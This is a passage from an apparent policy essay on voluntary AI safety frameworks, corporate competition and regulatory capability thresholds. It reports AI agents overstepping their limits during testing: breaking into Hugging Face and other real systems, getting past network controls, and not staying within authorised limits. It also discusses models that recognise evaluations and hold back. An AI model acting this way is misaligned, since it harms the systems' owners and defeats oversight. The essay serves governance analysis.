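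OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI systems that improve themselves. To qualify, a capability must threaten thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI therefore sorts risks roughly as the two-layer proposal would. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release. One with "Critical" capability also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

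OpenAI's Astra model was the first to go through the whole procedure at the Critical level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In the same announcement, OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient for release. Astra had refused 91.5% of requests in a test that tried to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relied on monitoring and restricted access for the rest.

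OpenAI made every important decision in this procedure. It defined Critical, assessed the model, chose the safeguards and decided they were good enough. Executives can reject the recommendations of an internal advisory group, and a board committee oversees the executives. Outside evaluators take part if OpenAI thinks a model needs deeper testing.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) leaves the final judgment on most risk assessments to the company's chief executive and a designated officer. It requires an outside review with published findings if Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed its threshold for automating AI research and the public version of the risk report omits information a safety researcher would need. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold it to its public mission, can also demand a review, which may be public or private. No reviewer can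 stop a release. Anthropic also promises to have a third party check about once a year whether the company followed its procedures, but this check does not cover whether its models were safe.

Developers know their models best, which is a reason to let them judge themselves, but the person who decides whether a safeguard is adequate also has to answer for any delay.

### When a competitor is less careful

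Both companies' frameworks also depend on what competitors do. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. To do so, it must confirm that this has happened, conclude that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the other developer. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had a similar condition. In it, Google DeepMind described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that Google's adoption of them might depend on other companies.

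Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses the lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. If a close competitor is careless, Anthropic can still pause but does not promise to.

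An example shows why companies write such clauses. Suppose developers A and B compete for $100 billion of profit. Each can wait until its safeguards are ready or release its model immediately. If both make the same choice, they split the profit equally. If only one releases immediately, it earns $80 billion and the other earns $20 billion. Each model released without safeguards has a 10% chance of causing an accident that costs each company $200 billion, so each such release adds an expected loss of $20 billion for each company. The table shows each company's expected net profit in billions of dollars.

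| | B waits | B releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A: 50, B: 50 | A: 0, B: 60 |
| A releases at once | A: 60, B: 0 | A: 10, B: 10 |

Whatever B does, releasing at once raises A's profit by $30 billion and its own expected losses by $20 billion, for a net gain of $10 billion. B is in the same position. Both therefore release at once and earn $10 billion each, although each would have earned $50 billion if both had waited. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The table leaves out the harm to everyone else, which is the main reason for public concern.

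A fine of more than $10 billion for releasing without safeguards would make waiting the better choice for each company, whatever the other did. Both would then wait and earn $50 billion, and neither would pay the fine. A developer can therefore sincerely want a law that forces it to wait, even if it won't wait alone.

The companies might manage without a law if they faced the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each waits as long as the other does, but once either breaks this arrangement, both release immediately in every later round. The company that breaks it gains $10 billion in that round and loses $40 billion in each later one. Keeping to the arrangement pays if the chance of another round is always at least one in five. This requires that each company can see what the other is doing and that there is a later round. Tan's model of the race to artificial general intelligence has no later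 round, because the winner takes everything.

Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is a version of this strategy, but Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether the promise applies. OpenAI has the same difficulty. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company says it paused training without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, even though this put it at a competitive disadvantage. Outside evaluators who could report on all the developers would make voluntary restraint easier to sustain, even if they had no power to block a release.

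Anthropic gives a different reason for not pausing alone, arguing that this could make the world less safe because the least careful developers would then set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. This doesn't follow from the table, in which expected accident losses halve if A waits while B releases at once. Anthropic's argument holds only if a careful developer's work reduces the danger from other companies' models by more than its own models add. That could be true, especially if the developer shares its research. But it is a convenient belief for a company that profits from continuing, and Anthropic's policy acknowledges that the situation "has not yet arisen".

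### Did developers break their promises?

The breaches that Anthropic has admitted were small. In October 2024 it reviewed its first year under the policy and found that it had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and the tests in one area weren't designed to establish the safety margin the policy required. The company considered the risk minimal in each case. Its revised policy extended the interval between tests from three months to six and replaced the fixed margin with a more general requirement. Its explanations for these changes were reasonable, since hurried tests tend to be worse and nobody knew how to calculate the margin with confidence. But if the policy had been a legal duty, the company would have had to persuade somebody else of this.

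OpenAI's treatment of Astra is harder to classify. Under the framework, OpenAI had to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that a significant number of Astra and other hacking-related workloads were still on hold, but some Astra training and testing was continuing because it met new security requirements. OpenAI could argue that it had not yet confirmed the Critical rating, or that the new requirements were the safeguards it had to specify.

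OpenAI also said in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model became Critical. It was still planning that update on 18 August, when Astra may already have crossed the threshold. If the rules had been binding, a regulator or court could have ruled on whether any of this was a breach, but under a voluntary framework only OpenAI decides what its rules mean.

Companies have also made promises jointly, including the commitments that the White House has collected since 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) graded 16 companies on how far their public disclosures showed them keeping those commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their model weights from theft. A company that protects its weights might still score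 zero, because it has good reasons not to publish the details. But the public can't tell which companies have protections, so the promise is hard to enforce even by embarrassing those that break it.

In Seoul in May 2024, companies including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI promised to publish safety frameworks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they had set. Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, but the second promise is much harder to check because the company chooses the threshold, measures the risk and can revise both.

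### Rewriting the promises

Anthropic openly weakened its best-known promise. Its original policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required it to pause training temporarily if its models outgrew its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures. The summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment in February 2026. The policy now binds Anthropic only to what it will do regardless of its competitors, and separately describes what it thinks the whole industry should do.

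In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one critic argues that the old policy was presented as unconditional and that making it conditional was a massive change. The old policy did let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a less careful competitor was about to reach the same threshold. But the summary, which was what most people knew of the promise, did not mention this exception.

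GovAI, a research institute, reacted rather negatively to the new version at first, but its assessment, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, stresses that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. The new version also requires Anthropic to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, including its reasons for thinking that the benefits justify them. In April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to demand outside reviews of these reports. But in July, Anthropic loosened the rule on who must be shown the complete reports, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

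Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, report that OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk in 2025. The company said that these harms did not meet its definition of severe harm and that it could address them through its usage rules. A supporter of the two-layer proposal might well agree, so removing a risk from a framework does not always weaken its protection against severe risks.

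*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists.

A framework that nobody could revise would also be dangerous, because tests designed in 2023 can't measure what models do now. Statutes and regulations need revision too, but an agency that wants to loosen a rule usually has to explain itself to people who will bear the risk. At Anthropic, by contrast, the chief executive and the officer responsible for its safety policy propose changes, and the board approves them.

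### The incidents of 2026

Last summer's events are better evidence that the frameworks were inadequate than that companies ignored them. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI monitored the internal work it considered most dangerous, but not every test or training run in which a model could use tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped, because, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated the model's abilities.

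Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the attack. If so, the company knew how to control the model but didn't apply those controls where they were needed. Its framework focused on release, and its strictest requirements during development applied only to Critical models. The framework did require protection against misbehaving models when OpenAI used a High model internally on a large scale. Whether OpenAI broke that rule depends on how OpenAI itself had classified the model and the test.

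Other developers had similar problems. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found evidence that its models had breached real systems during testing. According to The Next Web, three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations because of errors in the test setup. Meta and Google also disclosed test incidents. These companies had different frameworks but the same kind of accident, and the most likely explanation is that they all treated testing as a way to discover danger and paid too little attention to the danger of the tests themselves.

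OpenAI also learned in August of an intrusion into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It told the government on 10 September, at least ten days later. The transparency section of its framework covers test results and safeguards but sets no deadline for telling a system's owner about a break-in. A company could therefore follow that section fully and still not tell a victim for weeks.

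Such intrusions show that developers misjudged what their models could do and where they needed controls, the two judgments a framework most depends on. They don't show that a catastrophe was close, because people can usually repair the damage. Making the same frameworks compulsory would not have corrected either misjudgment. By May 2026 the frameworks were no longer entirely voluntary anyway. OpenAI (2026) had by then published a separate document explaining how its practices met new legal requirements in California and the European Union.

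### The companies that slowed down

OpenAI and Anthropic have both waited, although the table predicts that neither developer will. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August. It also extended its monitoring, which uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors. OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false.

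These measures did not prevent another escape. In September, an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's network controls and reached an outside chatbot. The company then stopped training and testing its most capable models until it had better safeguards. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a new system in which a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use and again before release. OpenAI now says that responsible training of frontier models should have no live internet access.

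OpenAI's decision to hold back a model that was nearly ready to sell is the strongest evidence that a voluntary framework can restrain a developer. The episode also shows that OpenAI learned from its mistakes faster than a legislature could have. But most of these pauses followed an incident, and OpenAI decided when each problem was solved. Lawsuits, official investigations and nervous customers had also made carelessness more expensive than it is in the table. The threat of binding rules may therefore partly explain the companies' restraint.

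Anthropic's record is also mixed. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in mid-August, while OpenAI was pausing, Anthropic maintained that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. By the end of the month, it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

In November, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the delay, and reports that Anthropic will extend it if progress is unsatisfactory by January. The delay is therefore better evidence of voluntary restraint than a pause after an accident would be. It also came less than two weeks after the company's shares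 began trading on the Nasdaq, when investors were watching closely. But six weeks is short, and we don't yet know whether either company would accept a delay long enough to lose the lead.

Both companies have also promised to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. Anthropic made the commitment in September and already has evaluators working inside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match that commitment. Evaluators with that much access might have noticed that OpenAI's monitoring was incomplete. They would help less if the company could choose them, dismiss them or ignore their advice.

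### The White House accord and the demand for law

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. AP reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it morally binding, but no court can enforce it.

The accord deals with part of the competitive problem. If auditors examined every company by the same standard and published what they found, each company could see whether the others were keeping their promises, which repeated cooperation requires. But the accord can't impose a fine on a company that leaves. A company that expected to gain $10 billion by leaving would lose only the value of its reputation. The other five would then face the same choice as the developer in the table whose competitor has already released its model.

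Amodei welcomes the accord but makes a similar objection. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he argues that one company retreating from its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public. On 30 November, he set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Developers would have to assess the risks of training and internal use as well as release, covering the stage at which the summer's incidents happened. Government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out compulsory tests. Evaluators would have the same access as employees, and the authorities could block training or deployment if a model's abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle.

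OpenAI also wants common standards, so that a company taking more precautions doesn't fall behind. Its latest proposal, published hours after Amodei's, would require developers to show that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass a set level of capability. InfoCom notes that OpenAI leaves open how anyone would enforce this and what part governments would play. Without enforcement, common standards would have the same weakness as the accord.

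People have reason to be suspicious when companies ask for regulation. An established company may want rules it can afford and a new competitor can't, or may hope a mild law will prevent a strict one. The first suspicion doesn't fit Anthropic's proposal well, because its spending and revenue thresholds would exempt small developers, but the second is harder to dismiss. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar, who is promoting a ban on superintelligence with Senator Sanders, considers a slowdown insufficient. Amodei replies that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

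Amodei wants the law to require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors, but Anthropic will voluntarily try a wait of only 14 days. This difference suggests that the competitive problem is real, whatever the company's other motives.

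## How could a capability threshold separate the two layers?

A law that makes developers wait has to specify which models the wait applies to. Under the voluntary frameworks, each developer decides this for itself. A public authority needs a measure that it can apply to every developer and that gives results early enough to act on. But the measures that track the danger most closely come late and are easy to dispute, while the early, simple ones track it only loosely.

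### Five things a law could measure

| Measure | What someone counts or judges | When the answer comes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations used in training | Roughly, before training | Efficient or specialised models, and gains made after training |
| Tested capability | Performance on dangerous tasks | During or after training | Abilities that the tests fail to draw out |
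| Estimated risk | The chance and severity of harm | After tests and a study of attackers and defences | Routes to harm that nobody thought of |
| Size of possible harm | Deaths, injuries or financial losses | As a forecast before release, for certain only afterwards | How likely the harm is |
| Revenue or spending | A company's accounts | Every year | Small developers with dangerous models |

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, and California's frontier AI law of 2025 sets one at 10²⁶. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, can perform about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. A developer would need more than half a million A100s to reach California's threshold in a week.

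Large training runs are expensive, so developers estimate in advance how much compute they will use. A company that rents out computers can also check the amount without seeing how the model works. But compute is only an indirect measure of risk. More compute makes a model better at predicting its training data, which usually makes it more capable, and a more capable model may be more dangerous. Each of these relationships is loose. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because specialised tools need far less compute. Heim and Koessler are unsure that compute is a good guide to the danger of such tools, since the quality of the data matters more.

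Counting the computing is also difficult. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether the total should include failed training runs, or the computing used by one model to write training material for another. The EU's law includes the computing for such material, while Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that no existing regime has an independent technical way to check the figures developers report. Cloud companies could check some of them, but not those of a developer that owns its data centres.

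Capability tests measure the danger much more directly. Evaluators can ask a model to break into a protected network, or have specialists judge its advice on laboratory work. But as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out, people often learn what a system can do only after its developer has trained it, or even released it. Results that arrive after training come too late to trigger a duty to guard the model's weights during training. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a capability threshold, like the threat of lawsuits, could discourage developers from looking for dangerous abilities, because finding one would bring them under the law.

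In principle, a government could skip these stand-ins and limit the risk itself. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how other industries do this. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Whether a risk limit is met depends on defences as well as the model. For example, the same advice about pathogens is less dangerous in a country where every DNA supplier checks its orders.

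Suppose a government decided that a new model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a man-made pandemic. If 50 people a year tried to cause one, the model could raise each person's chance of success by no more than 1 in 500,000. No experiment could detect such a small change, and nobody knows whether 5 people or 500 would try. Koessler and colleagues also worry that a strict limit would tempt companies to produce low estimates of risk. They therefore recommend using risk limits mainly to help decide which capabilities are too dangerous, and then basing decisions on the capability thresholds. They think regulators should set the risk limits because they have more legitimacy than companies to decide how much risk the public should accept.

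A law can define the risks it covers by the size of the possible harm, such as more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Size alone can't identify the dangerous models, because almost any widely used model could conceivably contribute to 50 deaths. A legislature has to add a condition about likelihood, such as "foreseeable", and applying that condition still requires estimating the risk. Some laws use the number of users as a stand-in for the scale of harm. The EU, for example, applies stricter rules to online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in Europe. User counts make sense for harms that add up across many people, but most of those belong in the market layer. They don't work for a harm like a pandemic, which a single user could cause.

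Revenue and spending are the easiest measures to check, and they change more slowly than the technology. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a law covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor requested, raises concerns about thresholds based on company size. It cites the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small developer can build an influential and potentially risky model. A general measure of size would also cover large companies in other industries that are only trying AI out. Counting only AI spending would exclude those companies, but it would still miss small developers with risky models.

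### Screening in two stages

A law can combine several measures. The size of the harm can define which risks the binding layer covers, and risk estimates can help set the capability threshold. Tests can then show whether a model crosses that threshold, while compute or spending determines who must run the tests. Heim and Koessler recommend a two-stage design like this, in which a proxy threshold triggers tests and the results trigger the costly duties. The California report likewise concludes that compute, if a law uses it at all, works best as an inexpensive initial filter.

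Suppose a developer plans a training run above the proxy threshold. It notifies the authority and protects the model's weights from the start, because they could be stolen before testing is finished. Evaluators test the model during and after training. If the model can give a novice effective help with a pathogen, the developer must add safeguards that the authority accepts or withhold the model. If it can't, the developer may release it and drop any precautions that proved unnecessary.

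The EU's law has part of this flexibility. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, but the developer can try to show otherwise, and the European Commission can designate a model below the line. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission gained the power to investigate and fine these developers on 2 August 2026. The Commission therefore has little experience yet of disputes about whether a model poses systemic risk.

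Neither stage should affect whether a victim can sue, because the threshold divides risks rather than companies. Heim and Koessler say that tort law should not depend on compute. Victims could still sue a developer for ordinary harms whether its model fell below the proxy threshold, triggered the pathogen rules or passed every test.

### Two kinds of mistake

Suppose 2 of the 20 models above the proxy threshold are dangerous. The tests flag 90% of dangerous models and clear 80% of safe ones. On average, they flag 1.8 of the dangerous models and miss 0.2. They also flag 3.6 of the 18 safe models. So only a third of the flagged models are dangerous, even though the tests are right most of the time.

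Without the proxy threshold, testing would flag many more safe models. If the 20 models came from a pool of 1,000 and the other 980 were safe, testing the whole pool would flag another 196 safe models. But the threshold helps only if the dangerous models are above it. If one of the two were below, nobody would test it, and the expected number of missed models would rise from 0.2 to 1.1.

Evaluations usually produce a score, and someone has to choose the score at which a model counts as dangerous. A lower cut-off catches more dangerous models but also flags more safe ones. The table adds two other cut-offs to the example.

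| Cut-off | Dangerous models caught | Safe models cleared | Safe models flagged | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 50% | 9 | 0.02 |
| Middle | 90% | 80% | 3.6 | 0.2 |
| High | 60% | 95% | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Let F be the cost of flagging a safe model and M the expected cost of missing a dangerous one. Moving from the middle cut-off to the low one flags 5.4 more safe models and misses 0.18 fewer dangerous ones. The change is worthwhile if

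0.18 × M > 5.4 × F,

or in other words if M is more than 30 times F. By the same reasoning, the middle cut-off is better than the high one if M is more than 4.5 times F.

If flagging a safe model causes a delay that costs $1 billion, and missing a dangerous one causes $2 billion of mostly repairable damage, the high cut-off is best. If the damage is $10 billion, the middle cut-off is best. If a missed model has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, the expected cost of missing it is $100 billion, which justifies the low cut-off despite its nine false alarms. If that expected cost is above $450 billion, the authority should treat all 20 models as dangerous, because even the low cut-off would miss too much. Two people who agree about how accurate the tests are could therefore need different policies. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 20 should reject the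 tests as a basis for release, while someone who puts it at 1 in 5,000 should choose the high cut-off.

The cost of a false alarm also depends on what the flag triggers. If it triggers only a second round of tests costing $10 million, the low cut-off is worthwhile even if a missed model would cost just $1 billion. For this reason, Heim and Koessler hold that crude measures should trigger cheap duties and that expensive duties need more precise measures. A legislature that wanted to block releases based on compute alone would have to set the cut-off very high or accept many needless delays.

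### What recent models show about measurement

Training compute used to be a fairly good guide to a model's capabilities. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that when developers improved their models mainly by making the initial training run larger, regulators could track chips and electricity and predict roughly what each new model would be able to do. This has become harder. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, concluded in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, a weaker model released about six months earlier. A compute threshold between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but missed GPT-5. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the earlier example of OpenAI's o1-mini, which was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations but was better at coding and mathematics than many larger models.

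Developers now get better answers by letting a model compute for longer when someone uses it, a stage called inference. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing compute thresholds and finds that none attaches any duty to inference. A model that is harmless when it runs for a second might be dangerous when it runs for a day, but the law would treat both uses alike. However, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that many techniques stop helping after a certain point, so a user with an old model and 100,000 times the usual computing power might waste most of it. The article suggests keeping the threshold at 10²⁶ operations for ordinary models and adding a much lower one, perhaps 10²⁴, for models that have had extra training to benefit from long inference.

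Counting inference directly would be even harder. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous* (2025) observes that several parties can share the work, and that an AI agent can store its results for another agent to use later. An official would then have to decide whether the agents' work was one long computation or two short ones. Some agents may also keep learning while they work, which blurs the line between inference and training.

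These problems make capability tests more important, but the tests have trouble keeping up with the models. OpenAI first treated a model as having High hacking ability, as a precaution, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. It confirmed Astra's Critical rating on 1 September. An authority that reviewed its tests once a year could have missed the whole interval between the two levels. Both ratings were OpenAI's own, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the models rather than the company's judgment.

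METR, the evaluator that helped develop the first voluntary frameworks, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take a skilled human. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least that level. The test can still show that a model has passed an eight-hour threshold, but not whether one very strong model is more dangerous than another. An authority would need to know that if its strictest duties began at tasks of, say, a month.

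Models can also sometimes tell that they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models a mixture of test transcripts and real ones. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline. The danger is that a model will recognise a test and hold back. One that recognises a hacking test but tries its best still reveals its ability. If holding back cut the share of dangerous models that the tests caught from 90% to 50%, the number missed in the example would rise from 0.2 to 1. The tests would still flag 3.6 safe models, so an official would see little sign in the results that anything was wrong.

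Tests can overstate danger too. Models do well on written questions about virology, but a criminal would need to succeed in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks resembling the steps needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. Some could use mid-2025 AI models and the internet, and the others only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the central sequence of tasks, compared with about 7% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant.

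This is good evidence that a high score on a written test doesn't by itself make a model dangerous, but weaker evidence that the models gave no help. Only about nine people in the trial completed the sequence, so the researchers could have detected only a very large effect, and the AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. We also can't draw conclusions from the result about models released since. A trial like this is useful for checking whether quicker tests measure the right thing, but it takes months to run and report, which is too slow for deciding on each release.

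### How the line decays

A dangerous ability gets cheaper to produce after it first appears. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the computing for a training run of 10²⁶ operations cost about $70 million, and that the amount of computing a dollar buys on AI chips doubles about every 2.1 years. If better algorithms also halve the number of operations needed for a given ability each year, then after four years a developer could reproduce an ability that first required 10²⁶ operations with about 6 × 10²⁴, at a cost of roughly $1.2 million. That run would fall below the EU's compute threshold, and a company could afford it with far less than $500 million in revenue or $1 billion in spending.

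Lowering the threshold to catch small models that have become dangerous would also bring in universities and start-ups, most of whose models would be harmless. Even a fixed threshold will probably cover many more models over time. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, counted about 30 publicly available models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations in April 2025, and 2 with more than 10²⁶. Their median forecasts for the end of 2028 are 165 and 81. A fixed threshold can therefore cover more and more models that nobody worries about while still missing dangerous small ones.

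The threshold could instead move with the largest training run. Kumar and Manning forecast that the number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest run would stay at around 14 to 16 a year. This would suit an authority with a fixed number of staff, but it assumes that existing capabilities become safe as new ones arrive. Suppose the largest run is 10²⁷ operations, so that the threshold is 10²⁶, and that the largest run grows fourfold each year. A new model of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would be covered now, but an identical model released two years later would be exempt because the threshold would have risen to 1.6 × 10²⁷. That exemption is reasonable for hacking if defenders have repaired their systems in the meantime, but not for a pathogen against which nobody has a vaccine.

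Open-weight models shorten the process, because people can download them instead of training their own. Recent estimates put the best of them about four months behind the best closed models. Those estimates come from general tests, so the gap may differ for a particular skill such as virology. If the gap were the same, rules that covered only the leading closed developers would delay the spread of a dangerous ability by about four months. Software companies could repair many flaws in that time, but no country could prepare for an unknown pathogen.

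The binding layer would have to cover anyone who publishes the weights, including developers too small to meet a revenue or spending threshold. It would still not reach developers in countries without such rules. The threshold can still control a danger when it first appears, while only a few companies can build the model and the authority has a chance to learn what the model does. For abilities that spread easily, the threshold does little more than delay the danger.

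### Staying just below the threshold

Companies also change their behaviour to avoid thresholds. Many French labour laws apply only to companies with at least 50 employees. Using French data from 1995 to 2007, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen found unusually many companies just below that size and a sharp drop at 50 (*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, 2016). They estimated that the rules had the same cost to a company as a 2.3% tax on labour.

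Heim and Koessler think a compute threshold is hard to evade, because a developer that uses less compute gets a weaker model. This is persuasive for a company that would have to cut its training run by nine-tenths, but less so for one near the threshold. A model trained with 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations is almost as good as one trained with 10²⁶, just as a French company with 49 employees is almost as productive as one with 50. Staying just under the threshold does limited harm if the dangerous models are far above it. The French case is mainly a warning against setting the threshold where many developers are likely to be.

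Developers, however, may be able to stay under a compute threshold and still build a highly capable model. *Beyond Training* relays a list by Pistillo and Villalobos of ways to do this. A developer can adapt a smaller model that someone has already trained, reuse parts of existing models, enlarge a model instead of starting again, or rely on more inference. A developer that does this gives up little of what it wanted, unlike a French employer that stops hiring. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect regulators to respond by investigating how companies train their models, which would take up scarce staff without making anyone safer.

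A company could avoid a spending threshold by moving its research into several smaller businesses, so a statute would have to count companies under common control together. A capability threshold may be the easiest kind to avoid, because a developer that wants a low score can give its testers too little time or too few tools. The two-stage design limits this by making tests compulsory before anyone knows the result, but it works only if someone other than the developer checks how hard the testers tried. The California report gives a cautionary example from New York, where an AI law let companies decide for themselves whether it applied to them, and compliance was poor.

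### Revising the rule, or regulating the company

Thresholds go out of date and developers find ways around them, so the usual remedy is to revise them regularly. The European Commission can change the EU's figure to reflect better algorithms and hardware. Under a more cautious bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, the US energy secretary could propose a replacement for the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but Congress would have to approve it, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Requiring approval protects developers from an official who wants to regulate everyone, but a single delayed vote could leave the law lagging behind a technology that went from High to Critical hacking ability in seven months.

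The California report recommends that lawmakers let regulators change the threshold's measure as well as its number. This seems wise, because a new figure for training compute wouldn't solve a problem caused by inference. One compromise would let an agency quickly add a model to the list for a limited period, and require the legislature's approval to make the addition permanent. Developers would have less certainty than under a fixed number, but they would know the limits of the agency's discretion.

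Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to regulate the company. Once a developer spent enough on AI, the law would apply to how it trains, tests, guards and uses all its models. This would remove the argument over whether o1-mini was large enough to count, and it would also cover dangers that don't come from any one model. For example, a foreign government might steal the design of a powerful training method, or a company's staff might combine a highly capable agent that lacks knowledge of pathogens with a weaker model that has it. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, whose products can become risky overnight because of a failure elsewhere in the business, whereas a medicine doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

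The summer's incidents support Ball and Ramakrishnan, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, before any release. But a rule about companies replaces only the proxy threshold. Someone still has to use capability tests to decide which abilities require a safeguard and which models a developer must withhold. Developers would have less reason to avoid looking for dangerous abilities, since finding one would no longer bring the company under the law, but it could still delay a product. Ball and Ramakrishnan also deliberately leave out small companies to spare them the burden, so a spending threshold would not cover the developer with $1.2 million and a four-year-old idea.

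Controls at other points can catch some of the risks a threshold misses. Compulsory screening of DNA orders, for example, would also apply to a buyer who got advice from an open-weight model that no threshold covered. Heim and Koessler support requiring large computing providers to know who their customers are, which could help against an attacker who needs somewhere to run hundreds of copies of a stolen or downloaded model. These controls are most useful where an attacker must buy something from one of a few suppliers. They are less useful against hacking that needs only a modest computer, or against an AI system that escapes inside its own developer's data centre. However, only a few large companies now build the systems most likely to escape, and a regulator can identify them from their financial accounts.

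## What do existing laws and bills make binding?

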